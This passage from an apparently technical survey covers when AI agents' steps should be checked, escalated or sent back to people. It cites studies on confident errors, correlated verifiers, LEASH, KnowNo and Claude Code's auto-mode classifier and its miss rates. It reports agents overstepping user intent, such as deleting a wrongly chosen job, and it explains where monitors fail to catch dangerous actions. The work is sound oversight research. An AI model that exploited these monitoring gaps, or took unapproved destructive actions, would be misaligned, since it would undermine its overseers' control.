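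*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes this kind of duplication after restarts. It also notes that payments, sent messages and deleted files often can't be literally undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined provide any rollback mechanism. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to keep a record of irreversible effects outside the restored context and use it to restrict what the agent may retry.

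Some effects can be compensated for instead. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. It classifies deleting account archives and completing financial settlements as irreversible. SagaLLM, a planning system that *POLAR* (2026) discusses, prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. Compensation may still leave some harm, since a recipient may act on the mistaken notification before the cancellation arrives.

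Before a proposed tool call runs, POLAR derives a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and rejects the call if its reversibility score is too low. This gives the loop a second trigger that doesn't depend on how likely the step is to be wrong.

The acceptance threshold can also depend on whether the agent can undo the step. In the worked example, 8% of accepted steps were wrong, which may be tolerable for opening a web page but not for making a payment. If a stricter threshold accepted only 60% of right steps and 5% of wrong ones, 98% of accepted steps would be right, and each would take about two proposals. Using this threshold only for irreversible actions would add few extra proposals to most runs, but it would not stop a wrong payment that the verifier scores highly.

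## Steps that are wrong and confident

A check can't repair a step that the trigger leaves alone, which puts a ceiling on every targeted scheme. Suppose each failed run contains one decisive error, and a share b of these errors fall on steps that the trigger doesn't flag. If checks repair a share r of the decisive errors on flagged steps, the share of failures that remains is

1 − r(1 − b)

With perfect checks, r is 1 and the share of failures that remains is b. If 40% of runs fail and b is 0.4, perfect checks on every flagged step still leave 16% of runs failing. Checks that repair 80% of flagged errors leave 21%. Halving b while keeping those 80% checks would lower the failure rate to 14%, which is a bigger improvement than making the checks perfect.

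A trigger's recall on all wrong steps gives only a rough estimate of b. In the invented table of 1,000 steps, the trigger missed 20 of 50 wrong steps, so b would be 0.4 if decisive errors were as easy to flag as the others. They may be harder to flag, because an agent may look up a fact when it is unsure but goes ahead when it is sure. Rahman and colleagues also found that agents often never acknowledge their first mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes agents' mistakes as occurring "early, confidently, and irreversibly", although this is a general observation, not a measurement.

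Lowering the threshold reduces b, but it may catch few more of the confidently wrong steps. If the signal takes the same values on these steps as on correct ones, flagging another 10% of all steps catches only another 10% of the confidently wrong ones, the same share as picking steps at random.

### Why more samples don't help

Suppose an agent picks the wrong customer account 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote over 15 attempts picks the wrong account 79% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. If the agent picks the wrong account 97% of the time, all 15 attempts agree on it in 63% of cases, and a check triggered by disagreement would not run in those cases.

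*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates a model's error in estimating unknown quantities into two parts. Each model has an average error on a question, and its individual samples scatter around that average almost independently (correlations between −0.01 and 0.03). Averaging more samples reduces the effect of the scatter but not the model's average error.

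As with forking points, low entropy limits what resampling can change. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, prove that

I(next token; outcome) ≤ H(next token)

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of token reveals about whether the answer will be right. If a model gives a probability of 0.97 to the wrong colleague and 0.01 to each of three others, its choice of name can reveal at most 0.24 bits about the outcome. He and colleagues use the bound to decide which tokens to adjust in training, but it also applies to resampling. The bound covers only the model's own choices, so a person who replaces the name could still change the outcome completely.

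Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well common signals detect repeated mistakes. They asked models short science and trivia questions and drew 15 more samples for each wrong answer. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they called the mistake a *self-consistent error*. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two question sets.

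| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Sample disagreement fails by definition here, because these are the errors on which the samples agree. In the other rows, token probability comes close to chance, while probes lose some accuracy but remain useful, at least when they are trained and tested on the same kind of question. When tested on a different kind, their AUROC for self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

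Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which makes a model repeat itself more, so the model was less certain of some of these errors than its consistency suggests. If a model is choosing between two one-token answers and gives one a probability of 80% at the normal temperature of 1, that probability rises to 94% at 0.5, and there is a 40% chance that all 15 samples give that answer.

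### Where confident errors come from

Some errors presumably come from falsehoods that a model learned in training. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training as possible causes, but they didn't test either explanation.

A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in six out of six attempts. They then put the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project. Of the resulting wrong answers, 10% to 40% were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The same questions tended to cause confident errors in both settings they tried, with an overlap of 28% for one model, compared with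 5% expected by chance. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models, prompts and measures of certainty.

These models had at most 27 billion parameters and answered without tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. But the experiment shows that a model that answers a question correctly in isolation may give a different answer halfway through a task, and its confidence in that answer won't necessarily be low.

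An agent can also be confident in a wrong step because it misread an instruction earlier. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel "my last order", meaning the last one delivered, and the agent takes it to mean the last one placed. The agent writes that order's number in its notes and later copies it into the cancellation form with almost no uncertainty, because the notes contain only one number. *LProp* (2026) describes this problem in agents that pass on a result without its uncertainty, so that later steps treat a tentative judgment as settled. A trigger based on uncertainty might have flagged the step where the agent interpreted the request, but the cancellation step shows too little uncertainty to set it off.

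An agent can also be confidently wrong because it lacks information. If it doesn't know that a customer has two accounts, it has no reason to hesitate over which one to use. Its action may be the best one given what it has read. Sampling again from the same context can't reveal the second account.

Training can make all of these errors harder to detect by raising a model's overall confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of how far confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.36. The standard deviation of the confidence scores fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, so a threshold set before training could flag almost nothing afterward.

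Resetting the threshold may not be enough, because training can also narrow the gap in probability between right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO narrowed this gap while raising the probabilities of both. Ma and colleagues argue that rewards for correctness lead a model to put all its probability on one correct solution. But spreading the probability over several correct solutions earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't require this concentration. Training can also counteract the problem. When Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13, compared with 0.44 for the original model, and accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO.

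### When a tool returns something false

In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty rises when a tool returns a faulty result. They used 53 customer-service tasks from a simulated online shop, where the agent can call 16 tools or reply to the customer. They replayed the correct actions up to an order lookup, then replaced its result with an error message, a record with a false order status, or a record with someone else's payment method. For each fault, they computed the entropy of Qwen3-8B's next choice among the 17 possible actions.

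There was little uncertainty to begin with. After a correct lookup, the median entropy was about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits), compared with a maximum of 2.83 nats for 17 actions. A choice between two actions with probabilities of 99.94% and 0.06% has roughly the same entropy as that median. The next table covers the cases where entropy started above 0.01 nats and so had some room to fall.

| Fault | Cases | Entropy fell below 0.01 nats | Most likely action changed |
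|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| False order status | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong payment method | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The faults often made the agent more certain. After an error message, this was usually sensible, because the agent became nearly sure that it should look up the order again. The false status produced a few large rises in entropy, including one of 1.2 nats, but they didn't last. At every later step, the median change in entropy for all three faults was within 0.0011 nats of zero.

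The false status was also the most dangerous fault. Including later steps, it changed the agent's most likely action 15 times. None of these changes was to rereading the record, and nine were to actions that would alter the shop's data, such as changing an order. An entropy trigger would have missed most of the false record's effect, and the agent would have been close to acting on that record.

The study covers only one small model, and it doesn't show how many tasks would have failed, because Xu and colleagues kept replaying the correct actions after the fault. The entropy also covers only the choice of tool, so an agent could be certain that it should cancel an order but unsure which one, and its doubt wouldn't be measured. Xu and colleagues cite other work in which the entropy of an agent's written reasoning rises from the middle of a run when its tools are unreliable, so reasoning entropy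 may reveal some problems that action entropy doesn't.

### Asking a different model

If a model repeats its own mistakes, a verifier from another family (a group of related models, usually from one developer) might catch them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Verifiers from other families gave the largest gains, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Part of other families' advantage may come from pairing strong verifiers with models that are often weaker and leave more errors to find.

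*Verification Mirage* (2026) compares how readily verifiers accept wrong answers to questions about medical images, adjusting for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each model's errors are. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, although it wasn't told which model had written the answer.

The gain from using a different model as a reviewer depends on which model it is. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and documentation, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus in a new session and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may reflect GPT-5.4's ability more than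 its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that a capable verifier works better. They added a probe of a second model to detect the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.88 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.87 with a 72-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family. With three-billion-parameter models from either family, it rose only to 0.84 or 0.85.

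Different models often share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from models preferring certain answer letters rather than from what they know. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces part of the correlation in its own data to this preference.

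Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better and were right about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.56. The formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 1.4 for these three. Correlations between leading models and small open-weight models were much lower, at 0.07.

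A low correlation doesn't by itself make a good check. Suppose a second judge makes the same choice independently, and any disagreement raises an alarm. Hossain and colleagues' averages imply roughly the following results when the first judge is 92% accurate:

| Second judge | Errors caught | Correct answers disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, no correlation (hypothetical) | 92% | 8% |
| Another leading model, correlation 0.56 | 40% | 4% |
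| Small open-weight model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 55% | 33% |

The small model catches more errors but also flags a third of the correct answers as wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

Adding more models doesn't remove errors that they all share. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor*. If each of M models is right with probability p on a question, and a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s, the floor is

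sᴹ × average of (1 − p)ᴹ over all questions

More models usually lower this number, but not on questions where p is close to 0 and s is close to 1. For a trigger that flags any disagreement, b is the floor divided by the share of questions the panel gets wrong. Liu's figures give these values:

| Questions | Panel wrong | All models give the same wrong answer | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
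| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 63.1% | 3.0% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 54.2% | 14.3% | 26% |

The floor is low on the easiest questions, but more than half of the panel's few remaining errors there occur without disagreement. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of them. The error rates on the last two sets are also surprisingly high for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of those errors may come from how the experiment collected or graded answers.

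The problem is more severe with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

All these studies concern answers, reviews or judgments, not agents' actions. They support using a capable verifier from another model family, but a team that assumes the verifier's errors are independent of the agent's will overestimate how many errors the verifier catches.

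### Testing the facts and flagging by stakes

A check can also bring in new information. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that even a verifier running on the agent's own model can improve results, because it can look up a source or repeat a calculation for a specific claim. The agent has the same tools but may have had no reason to question that claim.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the shop's database stayed correct and only one lookup returned a false record, so a second lookup would have exposed the false status, however confident the agent was. If the database itself had been wrong, the second lookup would have returned the same error, and only a separate source, such as the customer or the warehouse, could have revealed it. The wrong payment method was easier to detect. In 30 of the 31 cases where the correct method appeared earlier in the conversation, the false one was less predictable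 from the conversation.

Tests written by the agent often miss misread instructions. An agent that cancels the wrong order can still confirm that the cancellation went through. The test has to compare the canceled order with the customer's words, and if those are ambiguous, only the customer can say which order they meant.

An uncertainty trigger won't start a test for a confident step, but a trigger based on stakes can, because it depends on what the action would change. A rule that checks every change to the shop's data would have flagged nine of the 15 redirected actions in the false-status cases. Combining both kinds of trigger lowers b, the share of decisive errors that go unchecked. If the uncertainty trigger misses 40% of decisive errors and the stakes trigger flags half of those, b falls to 20%, and perfect checks would cut a 40% failure rate to 8% instead of 16%.

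High stakes can justify a check even when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of the $500 refund. But if the agent is confident about the refund, resampling would mostly produce the same decision, so the check has to examine the evidence behind it. Choosing which steps to check by their stakes also does little to prevent damage that comes from many small steps, or from a harmless-looking step, such as misreading a figure in a report, that matters only later.

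### Random audits of unflagged steps

A random audit can estimate how many errors the triggers miss. Suppose a system leaves 40,000 steps unflagged in a month and 0.5% of them, or 200, are wrong. Auditing 2% means checking 800 steps and finding about 4 errors. Fixing those would still leave about 196.

The estimate is rough too. If auditors find 4 errors in 800 steps, the 95% confidence interval for the full 40,000 steps runs from about 55 to 510 errors. If checks on flagged steps found another 300 errors in the same month, the unflagged share of all errors could be between 15% and 63%. Auditing 10% of the steps would turn up about 20 errors and narrow the range considerably, but it would mean checking five times as many steps. To estimate b itself, the auditors would also have to judge which errors were decisive.

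The audit needs a better check than the one used for routine steps. If its verifier tends to miss the same errors as the agent and catches only 40% of confident errors, the audit will find one or two errors instead of four and produce an estimated error rate of 0.2%. Since an audit covers few steps, it can use slower methods, such as tests against independent records or careful human review.

Audits can do more good when errors repeat. Suppose 50 of the 200 errors come from one false belief about the refund policy. A 2% audit has a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and correcting the agent's instructions could prevent similar errors in later months. The operators can improve the odds by auditing more of the steps that change something outside the agent, as long as they still audit some of the other steps and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

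## Handing a step to a stronger model or a person

Escalation passes the decision about a step to a stronger model or a person, while resampling leaves it with the agent that made it. Escalation usually costs more per step, so there should be a reason to use it.

### Grounds for escalation

One reason to hand off a step is that the agent is unsure how to proceed. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that had to collect certain photos into an archive but kept opening, inspecting and closing the candidates. A stronger model took over and finished the task.

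Another reason to hand over a step is that the action is damaging or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Someone should approve such an action even if the agent is confident about it.

The instruction can also be ambiguous. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. If the agent fills in the gaps, it makes a decision that belongs to the manager.

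The reason for escalating a step affects whether it should go to a stronger model or a person. A stronger model can sort the photos, but it lacks the information to identify which Sarah the manager means, and it has no authority to delete other people's training jobs.

Uncertainty and stakes combine as follows:

| | Mistake is cheap or easy to undo | Mistake is costly or irreversible |
|---|---|---|
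| **Agent is unsure** | Choosing between two search queries: proceed | Choosing which of two similar databases to delete: escalate |
| **Agent is confident** | Opening a file: proceed | Refunding $500 on the order number in its notes: check the evidence or ask for approval |

As in the earlier example of the query and the refund, a trigger based on uncertainty flags the uncertain steps in the top row but misses the confident, high-stakes steps in the bottom-right cell, while a trigger based on stakes flags the right-hand column. Ambiguous instructions can fall in either row, depending on whether the agent notices the ambiguity.

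Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested checks that depend on the proposed action instead of the agent's confidence. Before each tool call, a program checks that the required details are present and that the agent can confirm the state it relies on. A separate model then judges whether the user has authorised the action. They used 144 simulated personnel and server-management scenarios, 120 of them hazardous and 24 safe.

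Without the program, an agent running on GPT-4o blocked 53% of the hazardous actions and carried out 19 of the 24 safe ones. Written instructions to be careful raised the share of hazardous actions blocked to 83%, but the agent then carried out only one safe action. With the program, it blocked 90% and carried out 22 safe actions. Across seven models, the program blocked 88% to 91% of hazardous actions and let through 18 to 22 safe ones. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the scenarios contain the same kinds of gap that the checks look for. Someone also has to specify which details and approvals each tool requires.

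### LEASH: from a weak agent to a strong one

LEASH is a system for agents that operate a desktop computer. A small open-weight model starts each task and hands it to Claude Opus 5 if its hidden states look too much like those from its past failures. To set this up, Wang and colleagues recorded the small model's hidden states on 99 practice tasks and averaged them separately for successes and failures. The score of a new state h is

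u(h) = d²(h, successes) − d²(h, failures)

where d is the distance to each average, adjusted for how much the states normally vary in each direction. A higher score means that the state is closer to the failures.

The system computes a score after the model reads the task and another after each action, so it can hand the task to Opus before any work begins or partway through. The researchers set the thresholds with the aim of escalating a quarter of tasks at the start and half overall. Because a single high score triggers a handoff, they based the later threshold on the highest score in each practice run. Opus receives the instruction, the current screenshot and up to six recent steps, and keeps control until the task ends.

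The small model then monitors Opus, whose hidden states are not available. At every third step, the small model drafts the action it would take next, and the system scores the small model's hidden state. If the score is above the 90th percentile of the practice scores, the system discards Opus's pending action and prompts Opus to reassess its approach with more reasoning effort. Opus never sees the draft, so the small model can't steer it towards a particular action.

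The next table gives success rates and costs per task on 262 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Random escalation sends the same share of tasks to Opus. Opus alone solved 72.9% at $0.51 per task.

| Small model | Alone | Tasks escalated by LEASH | Random escalation | LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 45% | 60.0% ($0.30) | 67.2% ($0.36) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.4% | 64% | 61.7% ($0.38) | 73.7% ($0.41) |
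| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 43% | 55.4% ($0.28) | 66.0% ($0.35) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 51% | 63.3% ($0.32) | 69.8% ($0.36) |

With Qwen3.5, LEASH solved two more tasks than Opus alone and cost 19% less. The saving is modest partly because another copy of Opus divides every task into subgoals and checks progress on them. Even without escalation, running Qwen3.5 with this manager cost $0.14 per task.

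LEASH's lead over random escalation comes partly from later monitoring, as well as from choosing the right tasks. The random-escalation figures for Qwen3.5 match a mix of Qwen3.5's runs with the manager and runs that Opus handled from the start, without later monitoring. When Wang and colleagues switched the monitoring off, LEASH's success rate with Qwen3.5 fell to 67.9%, roughly halving its lead.

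The monitoring may not explain all of the other half. LEASH solved 15 more tasks with monitoring than without it, but only five of these extra successes came from the 31 tasks where the monitor intervened. The other ten came from tasks where it never intervened, so they are probably due to chance differences between runs.

The signal during the run only weakly predicts whether the current subgoal will fail, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.61 for the two small models with published figures. It still seems to help with the timing of handovers. On the tasks that LEASH escalated most often, its timing gave 64.6% success at $0.67 per task, compared with 60.4% at $0.79 when the researchers shuffled the timing.

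LEASH is better suited to rescuing a stalled run than to preventing damage, because it hands over to Opus only after the small model has taken the action that triggered the alarm. Its score estimates whether the small model will fail, but not whether Opus would do better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that escalation may not help on tasks that both models fail.

### KnowNo and calibrated asking

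LEASH's thresholds aim for a certain rate of escalation, and the success rate follows from that. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did the reverse. With their system, KnowNo, an operator chooses a success rate, and this determines how often a robot asks for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. KnowNo decides whether to ask as follows:

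1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. These options form the *prediction set*.
4. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

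The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses practice cases with known answers. Suppose the operator has 99 practice scenarios and wants the right action to be in the set at least 90% of the time. The system ranks the scenarios by the probability the model assigned to the right action, from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th value as the threshold. If new scenarios come from the same source, the next one is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its right action has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold.

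If the threshold is 0.15 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.30, both are in the set and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Poor probabilities tend to make the sets larger, so the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

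For a task with several steps, KnowNo ranks each practice run by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole run. Longer runs are more likely to contain a low probability, so they will tend to need a lower threshold and more questions.

A 90% guarantee from KnowNo is an average over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks for help. Suppose the robot acts without asking in 60 of 100 scenarios, and the person always answers correctly when the right action is in the set. All ten permitted failures could be among those 60, which would make one in six unassisted actions wrong. KnowNo therefore limits how often confident errors occur but doesn't detect them.

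The guarantee also depends on new tasks resembling the practice tasks and on people giving correct answers. For a software agent, a new tool, a new model version or a change in how users word their requests could invalidate the guarantee. The operator would then need a new set of labelled scenarios (Ren and colleagues used 400).

### Clarification by coding agents

Asking the user a question is most useful when only the user has the missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents recognise this situation. GPT-4o shortened the descriptions of 500 software problems, removing details such as error messages. A simulated user with the full descriptions answered the agents' questions.

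The six models almost never asked questions unless prompted. When the instructions required them to ask, all six solved significantly more problems than they did from the short descriptions alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own.

A second experiment gave the agents a mixture of short and full descriptions and let them decide whether to ask. The mild prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one said asking was critical to success. A question counts as missed if the agent had a short description and didn't ask, and as needless if it had a full description and asked.

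| Model | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not details were missing. Only Sonnet 4 both missed fewer necessary questions and asked fewer unnecessary ones. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may do better. But the test was easy in some ways, because the short descriptions left out a lot of detail and the simulated user was always willing to answer.

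The number of questions also matters because each one takes up the user's time. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It asked four questions per problem on average and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with six. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID without asking, and Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to ask about order. *Asking What Matters* (2026) proposes training models to ask more useful questions, partly to reduce the burden on users.

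Other work separates doubt about the request from doubt about the next action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this on tasks such as online shopping, where half of the requests lack details like colour or material. An agent told only to buy a jacket under $60 may be sure how to search for one but not which colour the user wants, and a single confidence score could hide the doubt about colour.

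Neither the user nor the agent can foresee every choice that will need the user's input, so asking good questions at the start of a run would not be enough. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected decisions that users of coding agents later objected to, such as a clean-up that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. They tested whether a monitoring model could identify the decision from the record before the user objected. The best of eight models scored 0.52 out of 1.

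### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how a widely used product handles escalation. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a fixed sequence, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. The user's own rules for allowing, denying or asking about particular actions come first.
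2. Reading files and editing those in the working directory normally need no check.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews almost everything else before it runs, including most shell commands.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

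This trigger depends on the stakes of the step rather than the agent's confidence. A wrong edit to a project file usually goes unchecked, but version control makes such edits easy to review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that first decides quickly whether to block an agent's action, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reasons at length only about the actions flagged in this first step. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. With this limited input, it can't always determine where the agent got a detail such as a job number.

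Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In a session with 200 harmless actions, the quick filter alone would block about 17, while the two stages together would block about one. The longer reasoning prevents many interruptions but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, and the default is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

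If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Returning the denial to the agent makes this tolerable, because after a false alarm the agent can usually retry once without interrupting the user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't approved overwriting the project's shared history. Under the current documentation, an approval has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite, and normally covers only one action.

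Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The classifier then has to catch misunderstandings, and it can do so only when they lead to an action that looks dangerous. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that deletion because the user might have meant another job. But if an agent misreads a request and makes the wrong edit to a project file, the classifier normally doesn't review the edit.

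Falling back to the user works only if someone is there to answer. In the original design, an unattended session stopped when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, after an experiment in which auto mode caught more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers) themselves.

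## How people review frequent alerts

When dangerous actions are rare, most alerts are false alarms, even if the detector is good. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the rest. It raises about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. At two minutes per alert, the review takes over three and a half hours, or about 24 minutes for each dangerous action flagged.

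A reviewer can also approve a dangerous action that the detector has flagged. If the detector flags nine of ten dangerous actions, a reviewer who recognises 80% of the real alerts stops about seven of the ten, and one who recognises 14% stops about one. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's attention and accuracy as alerts become frequent and mostly unimportant. It can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a sensitive detector.

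A stricter detector might flag 70% of the dangerous actions and 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 17 alerts, of which 7 are real. It stops more dangerous actions than the looser detector only if the shorter list of alerts raises v by more than 29% (a factor of 9/7). Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from hospitals, where for more than 20 years software has warned clinicians about their prescriptions.

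### Why clinicians override drug alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about problems such as a recorded allergy, a drug interaction or a dose that looks too high, and they can follow or override each warning. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies.

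These rates are less alarming because few alerts point to real danger. *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) covers 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals whose software gave no interaction alerts. In 70% of admissions, the patient received drugs that could interact. In 43%, the interaction was relevant to that patient's condition, and in 0.9% (11 admissions) it caused harm in hospital. The patients had 15,860 potential interactions, or about 1,400 for every admission with harm.

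An alert for each of these drug interactions would have been correct but would almost never have prevented harm. Similarly, a security alert about a login from abroad is correct even if the employee is on holiday. A detector for dangerous agent commands will also flag deletions of files that nobody needs. Its false-alarm rate depends on whether its operators count an alert as correct whenever the event was risky or only when it was harmful.

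Experts who review overrides often agree with the clinician. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. According to the figures that Poly and colleagues collected, experts considered 98% of the overrides appropriate for duplicate drugs and 97% for allergies, but only 62% for interactions. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) report that clinicians overrode about four in five of more than 150,000 allergy warnings, and that independent reviewers thought over 96% of those overrides were appropriate.

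Overrides of drug interaction alerts are harder to judge. In two intensive care studies from Poly and colleagues' review, reviewers rated 82% of these overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), so the studies probably differed in their alerts or their criteria. One of the most common reasons for an override was "will monitor". A clinician who prescribes both drugs and orders extra blood tests has acted on the alert, but this is still logged as an override.

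Some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices and found that 32% were inappropriate. The risks of these inappropriate overrides included heart damage and severe drops in blood pressure. The practices had already screened their alerts to remove unimportant ones.

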